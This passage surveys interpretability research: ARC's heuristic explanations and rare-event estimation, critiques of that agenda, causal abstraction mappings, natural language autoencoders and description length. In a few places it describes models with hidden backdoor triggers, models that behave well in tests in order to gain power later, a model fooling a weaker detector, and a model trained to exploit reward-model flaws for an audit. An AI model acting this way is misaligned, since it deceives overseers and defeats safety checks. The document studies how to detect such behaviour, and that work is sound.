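| Pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The total counts both the bits needed to state an explanation and the bits it leaves unexplained, so an explanation can't improve its score by moving bits from one kind to the other. Listing each of the 256 outputs as a separate fact would leave nothing unexplained, but the list would take 256 bits. For facts that a network has memorised, such a list may still be the best explanation available, and ARC accepts a lookup table if nothing else has a lower total.

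The score also helps researchers decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in reversed form and joining the halves with an OR gate. This fixed 23 yes/no choices that would otherwise have been random. The best total is also 23, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the corresponding number would be how much selection training applied to the weights, which is much harder to count.

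The example also shows how far off an unfinished explanation can be. Someone who had found only the first two patterns would estimate that the circuit outputs FALSE for about 56 of the 256 inputs, but it never outputs FALSE.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set a standard for how good these estimates should be. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then the output's variance divided by $N$. In its *matching sampling principle*, ARC conjectures that reasoning from the network's structure can do at least as well. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its parameters, that lets an estimator match the error of $N$ samples in about the time that $N$ runs would take.

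The estimator has to be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but means that the estimate is derived from the network's structure, not generalised from observed outputs. Suppose that, from the explanation alone, the estimate of a network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because the explanation provides no structural reason for the other inputs to produce 1 as well. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, and the estimator needs to receive it.

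ARC uses an example to argue that such an estimate can match sampling, which works on any network without understanding it. A simple analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but its true average is 0.49. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Several gates might reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can describe. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512 runs, it checks 512 different combinations and assumes an even split for the rest, which is slightly better than 512 random samples. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only to match sampling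 in general, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the average output. ARC therefore divides the input into a question $c$ and a remainder $x$. A single explanation has to serve for randomly chosen questions, with

$$\text{average over } c \text{ of } (\text{estimate}_c - \text{true average}_c)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N} \times \text{average over } c \text{ of } \text{variance}_c.$$

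There are $2^{100}$ possible 100-bit questions, so no explanation of reasonable length can list the answers. The requirement applies only on average, because an opponent could choose a question that amounts to an arbitrary hard computation.

The potential gain is largest for rare events. ARC imagines a second network that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the networks shows that the conditions are independent, all three hold on about one input in $10^{18}$. Estimating that rate by direct sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the three rates separately takes about three million.

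This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that some trigger, present in one input in a billion, makes all three true at once. Each condition's own rate rises by only 0.1%, which three million runs could not detect, but the rate of catastrophes is a billion times higher than the estimate. A heuristic explanation that misses the trigger would not reveal the error. The possibility of such a large error is not a reason to avoid estimating, but how far a very low estimate can be trusted depends on how thoroughly we have searched for shared causes.

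A useful explanation must also be possible to find. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which a procedure builds the explanation while the network trains. The procedure observes each update and uses at most a constant multiple of the training computation. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify using as much computation to explain a model as to train it.

### Following a distribution through a network

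The most developed result so far is for random networks, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. Each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$. Given one such network, the task is to estimate each output's average over normally distributed inputs.

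Their method, *cumulant propagation*, never runs the network on an input. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately what each layer does to that distribution. The version that tracks means and covariances works like this:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each input, and no covariance between inputs.
2. At a weight matrix $W$, update the vector of means $\mu$ and the table of covariances $\Sigma$ exactly: $\mu' = W\mu$ and $\Sigma' = W\Sigma W^\top$.
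3. At a ReLU, treat each neuron's input as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its average output is then $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the shares of inputs on which the two neurons are active.
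5. Repeat for each layer, and report the means at the output.

For example, a neuron whose input has mean 0 and variance 1 has an output with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If the inputs to two such neurons have a covariance of 0.1, their outputs have a covariance of about 0.025, because each neuron is active half the time.

The normal approximation is reasonable because each neuron's input is a sum of many weighted activations, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. The method is exact with a single hidden layer. In later layers, some departure from the bell curve remains because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a lopsided distribution. *Cumulants* of third and higher order measure this departure, since they are zero for a normal distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Wu and colleagues track all cumulants up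 to a chosen order $K$. In wide networks, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$.

Terms that involve the same neuron more than once need separate treatment. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so approximating it adds little error in a wide network, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment, the error no longer fell as the network got wider, and the method lost its advantage over sampling.

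Higher-order cumulants take a lot of memory and computation. At width 256, the table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a way to store it in factorised form, which reduces the storage at width $n$ from $n^3$ numbers to the order of $n^2$. This makes the method about $n$ times faster without changing its answer.

They prove two theorems about the time needed to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, each taking about $n^2$ steps.

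| Method | Time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Sampling | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cumulant propagation, basic | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cumulant propagation, factorised | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |

At width 1,000, the factorised version would therefore be about a thousand times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The theorems hold as the width grows while the number of layers stays fixed. The activation function has to be a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, though Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend. The required error cannot shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$, and for the factorised result $\varepsilon^2$ has to be of order $1/n^2$ or smaller.

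These theorems bound the method's average error over random networks, so they don't bound its error on any particular network. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the method doesn't show which ones. The inequality also wouldn't apply to a network that someone has selected or trained.

### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over $2^{34}$ samples (about 17 billion) for ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, their best versions had a lower error than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the error was typically 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases the gap was larger. With two hidden layers, the error was about 1,000 times lower. A standard refinement of sampling, which spreads the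 inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by at most about a factor of ten. Results were similar for two other activation functions.

The method's advantage is smaller in actual running time, though it still beats sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Much of that time goes into a few steps that the researchers have not implemented efficiently.

For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many operations as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, the typical error was below 30% of the true value.

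Sampling is very inaccurate here. An event with a probability of 1.8 in a million will usually not occur in 5,695 samples, so the estimate is usually zero. About one time in a hundred, the event occurs once and the estimate is a hundred times too high. The root-mean-square error is ten times the true probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate. To get within 30%, sampling would need more than six million samples, over a thousand times as much computation as the new method.

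When the probability falls to about two in a hundred million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695, the method is no longer clearly better than guessing zero. Zero is the least useful answer for someone who wants to know whether a catastrophe can happen.

Estimates of this kind could be used in training. Ordinary training adjusts a network using examples of its mistakes, so it can't correct a disaster that never occurs among the examples. If the estimated rate of the disaster is a formula in the network's weights, training can lower that rate without any examples of the disaster. Wu and colleagues tested the basic idea by training a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16 with random weights. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights, and the smaller network's weights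 stop being random as it learns.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an earlier ARC study of trained networks. Wu and Hilton took transformers with one to four layers and estimated how often the most likely next token would be a particular rare one, when prompts were drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution. They call this problem *low probability estimation* and compared two kinds of method for it.

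*Importance sampling* searches for prompts that produce the rare output, draws such prompts more often than they would naturally occur, and weights each success to correct for this. If $p(x)$ is a prompt's natural probability and $q(x)$ is the probability that the method draws it, each success counts as $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose a model gives the rare output exactly when the prompt contains a certain token, which one prompt in a million does. If half the drawn prompts contain it, each success counts as two in a million, and the average over all draws is one in a million, the true rate. But if a second token of the same rarity has the same effect and the search never finds it, the estimate is only half the true rate.

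*Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or logits on ordinary prompts and calculates how often they would reach the level that produces the rare output. It doesn't need to find a prompt that produces that output. For example, the rare token's logit might be 10 below the highest logit on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If this gap is normally distributed, it closes five standard deviations from the average, or about once in 3.5 million prompts. If extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, the true rate is higher.

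On the trained models, both methods did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better than the method closer to ARC's idea of reasoning from structure. That may be partly because the latter used so little structure. In the later tests on random networks, fitting a normal distribution to the final values was clearly worse than also using third-order cumulants. Nobody has yet shown that the same improvement would be enough to outperform importance sampling on a trained transformer.

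ARC still prefers methods that don't depend on finding an example, because some triggers are hard to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search would have to produce an input that convincingly appears to come from that year. ARC also describes a model that misbehaves when a prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no search could write the prompt.

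### Trained weights, depth and real text

The success with random networks doesn't carry over to trained ones, because low-order cumulants can miss learned structure completely. The earlier function that checks whether a secret subset of bits has an odd number of ones is an extreme case. Any smaller group of those bits is uncorrelated with the answer, so statistics on a few bits at a time don't reveal the rule. Trained networks are unlikely to be that extreme, but training selects weights for their combined effect.

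Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part. An explanation would describe the structured part, and cumulant propagation would handle the random part. They expect this to require access to the training history. ARC has reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained.

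The method's error also grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is proportional to $(L/n)^K$, and their test results roughly fit this. With $K = 3$, doubling the number of layers would make the squared error eight times larger, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can increase the error.

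Depth alone may not prevent these estimates from working on networks shaped like current language models, which are wide for their depth. Gemma-2-2B, for example, has a lower ratio of depth to width than a network with four layers of 256 neurons. But its layers also contain attention, and its weights are trained rather than random. ARC has started a contest for better methods on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes in its later rounds. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

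The inputs also have to come from a distribution with a known formula, such as the normal distribution in these tests. Real text has no such formula. One could use a second network to turn random numbers into text and analyse the two networks together, but the explanation would then have to cover whatever the second network had learned from real text.

### A former researcher's objections

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding good enough explanations as the likely main technical risk. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to think the agenda would not work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts the full plan's chance of success at about zero and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

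His greatest concern is facts about the world that a network has learned. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of who became president, and no analysis of its weights can explain that. An explanation must therefore include some facts without explaining them. But if we accept this for "Obama", we might also accept it for the observation that a model behaves well in every test. That would defeat the purpose, because a model might behave well in tests to gain power later.

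Matolcsi doesn't see how an automatic procedure could draw this line. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But a procedure that looked for such connections could use all its resources rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never reach the facts that matter for safety.

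In the discussion of the post, one defender of the agenda replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Training sorts out which facts a network memorises and which it derives from general rules, without anyone specifying them. A search for an explanation that ran in parallel with training could sort them the same way. The response was that training only has to find whatever improves performance. Hidden bad intentions need not improve performance, so a search for explanations would have to uncover them while ignoring many other facts equally irrelevant to performance.

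Matolcsi also doubts the belief behind the agenda that every surprising mathematical fact has a heuristic explanation not much longer than its statement. The Hadamard conjecture may be a counterexample. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1 and −1, whose rows are all at right angles to each other. Mathematicians expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

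He also raises a practical problem. If an explanation has to develop alongside the model from the start of training, ARC can't explain a model that already exists. A developer that kept refining an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch.

An ARC researcher who answered in 2025 largely accepted the point about learned facts, since any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. He also took seriously the worry that an estimate's error could be larger than the small probabilities it is meant to measure. An estimate that can be off by one in 10,000, for instance, can't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from none. But he thought a formal method for explaining networks would be useful even if the rest of the plan changed.

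A longer reply in 2026, by someone who had returned to ARC, described a changed plan. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the outside data as given. For example, an estimator should work out how much a chess network's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, and do this more accurately than playing many games would. The procedure no longer has to choose what to explain. A single explanation describes all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation on each question.

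The reply proposes preferring simple facts about the data. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a poor choice for a basic fact about the data. The writer would rather test this proposal after ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, and expects that if the plan fails, it will probably fail in those settings first.

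This answers the question of where to draw the line better than the 2025 version did, and ARC says much of its current agenda postdates the critique. But it requires explaining everything, which is even harder than choosing what to explain, and the reply acknowledges that this is more ambitious. The evidence so far comes mostly from random networks, which have no learned structure. The largest network in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, has only 1,408 parameters, yet ARC still presents the collection as a challenge for any method that aims at full understanding.

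## Does an explanation have to be smaller than the model?

An explanation has to be short if people will read it, because people read slowly. Computers read much faster, so an explanation meant only for a computer could be as large as the network and leave nothing out. The worry about lost information applies only if the explanation has to be much smaller than the network.

### Explanations longer than the rules

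In 2022 ARC considered the hope that explanations always have fewer parameters than the model. An explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in GPT-3's output might need no more than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. No person could read it, but a computer could search for it while training the model. If training were a random search through possible networks, searching for an explanation of the same size would take no longer.

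ARC rejected this hope because of the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But the only way to explain some correlation between cells might be to describe how a particular pattern of 250 cells behaves, and specifying that pattern takes about 250 bits. Such explanations can be arbitrarily longer than the rules.

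This doesn't conflict with the complexity gap theorem, which concerns explanations that reproduce every output. The rules reproduce everything that happens, but someone with only the rules must run the game to discover the correlation. The pattern also need not have high Kolmogorov complexity. If it is the smallest pattern with some property, a short program can find it by trying every pattern in turn, although the search might take longer than the age of the universe.

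A long explanation can still take little computation to find. The glider, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if the grid is large enough for them to arise often by chance. A search through random cells will then find gliders about as quickly as the game produces them. A given pattern of 250 cells has a chance of about 1 in $10^{75}$ of occurring at a particular place in a random starting grid. To cause a noticeable correlation, it would need a grid with about that many places, and simulating such a grid would take as much computation as the search. ARC considered it plausible that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model, and knew of no clear counterexample at the time.

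### Explanations that only a computer reads

By 2025, ARC expected the structure of neural networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. It proposes writing explanations in a formal language. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use them to estimate quantities such as the rate of catastrophic outputs, so they could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. The matching sampling principle is about explanations of this kind.

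Such an explanation can keep the weak directions, rare features and memorised facts that a readable one has to omit. It may also be easier to find. In ARC's 2022 example, a model predicts what a camera will record. When it predicts a smiling face, the explanation has to be detailed enough to show whether the prediction is based on a person being in front of the camera or on someone tampering with the camera, but nobody has to understand how the model represents a person.

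In exchange, people have to trust the procedure that finds the explanation and the algorithm that uses it. A compact proof doesn't require trust in the explanation, because a false one can only lower the guaranteed accuracy. A heuristic estimate has no such protection, and people can't tell from reading the explanation whether it omits something important. They can test the algorithm on events common enough to measure directly, but success there doesn't show that its estimates for much rarer events are right. They also have to trust whatever decides which outputs are catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a model could fool a detector less intelligent than itself.

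### Mappings that fit any network

A large explanation can also have so much capacity that it produces the right results by itself, whatever the target model does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go in causal abstraction, the theory of when an algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm with intermediate variables and a mapping that specifies where the network stores each variable. To test it for one variable, researchers:

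1. Run the network on two inputs and record both activations at some layer.
2. Use the mapping to rewrite each activation as a new list of the same length, in which certain entries represent the variable.
3. Copy those entries from the second list into the first.
4. Reverse the mapping and run the remaining layers on the result.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

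The share of swaps that pass is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Researchers usually restrict the mapping to linear functions such as rotations, but the theory allows any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a perfect mapping exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, if four conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations. At every layer, each possible output must have some activation that leads to it. Finally, the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

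Roughly, this works because every input has its own activation, so the mapping can use a lookup table to identify the input and the value the algorithm would give the variable. After a swap, the mapping can look up the algorithm's new output and return an activation that produces it. The mapping is then computing the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Under these conditions, quicksort and mergesort would both fit the same sorting network perfectly.

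Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using reversible neural networks. For the Alice and Bob task, their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time or in reverse. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million or more learned the task, yet the mappings reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases it proves.

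A flexible mapping can also hide differences between layers. In another test, a small network checked whether the first two of four items were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those answers agreed. Linear mappings fitted the first layers much better than the third, while flexible ones fitted every layer almost perfectly. But for an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first item, the flexible mappings' accuracy stayed around 50%, apparently because the mapping network was too small.

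Testing on new inputs can reveal that a mapping has merely memorised its training data. Accuracy on the Alice and Bob task was low when the test sentences contained none of the names from the training sentences. Restricting the mapping to linear functions also helps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in line with the model's own ability. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task. Linear mappings can also miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow in a mapping, and recommend deciding case by case.

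### Two language models and a paragraph of text

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have far more capacity than these mappings. If $V$ is the language model that turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ (the verbaliser), and $R$ is the one that rebuilds the activation (the reconstructor), training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|h - R(z)\|_2^2, \qquad \text{where } V \text{ writes } z \text{ from } h.$$

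The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the FVU.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that produce good reconstructions, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

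To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled the paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information isn't in the exact wording. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. As the score rose, the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

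An independent test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, shows that the score depends little on truth. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one from Claude's usual summaries and one from summaries they asked Claude to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which claims were true of the text.

| Initial summaries | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after | True claims before | True claims after |
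|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims are false. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the passage, scored 0.67. The false claims may also vary systematically with the passage. Claude's false summary of an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop mentioned Portuguese fishing villages. If Claude tends to make that mistake about such crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat a mention of the villages as a sign of those crafts. Such a code would survive paraphrasing and translation, so Anthropic's check wouldn't detect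 it.

Training removes words that don't help reconstruction. When the experimenters ended every initial summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help to tell them apart, and it took up space in a text of at most 150 tokens. False claims can remain because they may still help to identify the activation.

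These experiments used one small, older model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for the same model. Claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were true much more often: 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Its score, 0.61, was lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder.

The verbaliser may also add things that the activation doesn't contain, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about flaws in reward models from an invented Oxford study, and then learned to exploit them. Automated auditors with the autoencoder could discover this cause without access to the training data, but those with an SAE could not do so reliably. The verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study and could have made the connection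 itself. However, descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer did not mention reward models, so the descriptions seem to depend at least partly on the activation. Either way, an auditor can use the lead, because other tests can confirm it.

The best evidence that the descriptions capture something in the model comes from editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

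The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't name an answer. Such results support the general content of a description but not each claim in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, then checking them with other methods.

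### Counting the explanation and its corrections

Reconstruction scores don't penalise an explanation for having too much capacity, while a simple limit on length doesn't penalise its errors. The *minimum description length* principle counts both, much as surprise accounting does:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the explanation} + \text{bits needed to correct it}.$$

A copy of the network needs no corrections but takes as many bits as the network, while a one-line summary takes few bits but needs corrections almost everywhere. If the explanation relies on a flexible mapping, the bits needed to state it include the mapping's own weights. Sutter and colleagues mention description length as one of several remedies tried for overly powerful probes.

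A small example shows how the sum can determine the size of a dictionary. Suppose each activation has 100 numbers of 8 bits each, or 800 bits. Each activation is made by adding three directions, one from each of three groups of eight, so there are 24 directions and 512 possible activations. We want to send 1,000 activations, and each dictionary entry takes 800 bits.

The small dictionary has half of the directions in each group, so it covers all three parts of only one activation in eight. About 875 activations therefore need an 800-bit correction. The large dictionary has one entry for every possible activation. The code takes 9 bits per activation in each case, because 3 bits can name one of eight directions or mark a direction as missing, and 9 bits can name one of 512 entries.

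| Dictionary | Bits for the dictionary | Bits for the codes | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 entries | 9,600 | 9,000 | 700,000 | 718,600 |
| 24 entries | 19,200 | 9,000 | 0 | 28,200 |
| 512 entries | 409,600 | 9,000 | 0 | 418,600 |

Sending the activations without a dictionary would take 800,000 bits. The total is lowest for the dictionary of true directions, but a sparsity penalty would favour the one with 512 entries because it uses one feature per activation instead of three. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar compromise for handwritten digits. At the same reconstruction error, narrower dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, wider ones learned nearly whole digits, and one of intermediate width learned pen strokes.

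With more data, the dictionary takes fewer bits per activation, and the length of the codes matters most. Ayonrinde and colleagues use code length to decide when a feature should split into narrower ones. Suppose two properties are each present on 20% of tokens. An SAE can have one feature for each property, or three features that are never active together: one for tokens with only the first property, one for tokens with only the second, and one for tokens with both. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, stating whether it is active takes $h(p)$ bits on average, where $h$ is the function from the coin-flip example. The table gives the average number of bits per token.

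| Tokens with both properties | Active features, two or three in dictionary | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.40 or 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 18% (closely linked) | 0.40 or 0.22 | 1.44 | 0.96 |

A sparsity penalty always favours splitting because it lowers the number of active features, whereas description length favours it only when the properties occur together often enough. Using description length instead could prevent some of the waste found in large dictionaries, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

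In their formal definition, Ayonrinde and colleagues look for the shortest description that keeps the reconstruction error, or the rise in the model's loss, within a set tolerance. They don't count the bits needed to correct the remaining error. Counting them makes a large difference in their GPT-2 example, where the code explains 93% of the variance and takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the activation itself. If the receiver needs the original precision of 7 bits per number, and the unexplained share is the same for all 768 numbers, the errors have about a quarter of the spread of the original numbers. Each correction then takes only 1.9 bits less than the original number. Together the corrections take about 3,900 bits, which brings the total to about 5,300, almost as many as the activation. Leaving out the order in which the code lists features would save another 300 bits or so.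 The SAE therefore compresses the activation substantially only if errors of this size are acceptable, so a tolerance based on the change in the model's output is more meaningful than one based on variance.

### Simplicity among other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* includes description length in a broader framework drawn from the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* counts the entities in an explanation, such as active features, *conciseness* is its description length, and *complexity* is its Kolmogorov complexity. In the example with three dictionaries, the one with 512 entries gives the most parsimonious account of each activation but is far from the most concise overall.

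They also adopt an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. In their definition, this means that no small edit to an explanation $E$ increases

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. With logarithms to base 2 and $k$ in bits, this is the total description length with a minus sign. An exception that takes 20 bits to state and saves 12 bits of corrections makes the explanation worse, while one that saves 50 bits belongs in it.

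Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAE explanations are too easy to vary. The strengths of some features could change with almost no effect on the model's output, and researchers often enlarge dictionaries without clear justification. Circuits for related tasks are usually separate explanations even when they share components, and no general laws connect them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest. Compact proofs use computation as the measure of simplicity, which can rank explanations quite differently from description length. A brute-force proof is easy to state but takes trillions of steps, just as the rules of the Game of Life are short but most of the work is in running them.

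The framework has no formula for combining the virtues, and the researchers rate them by their own judgement. But a second virtue is clearly necessary, because description length can't distinguish well between the two Qwen autoencoders, which have the same network size, the same limit on text length and nearly equal errors. They differ in fruitfulness, or success on new data. Someone who reads that a baking recipe is about dogs will predict the wrong continuation, even if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately.
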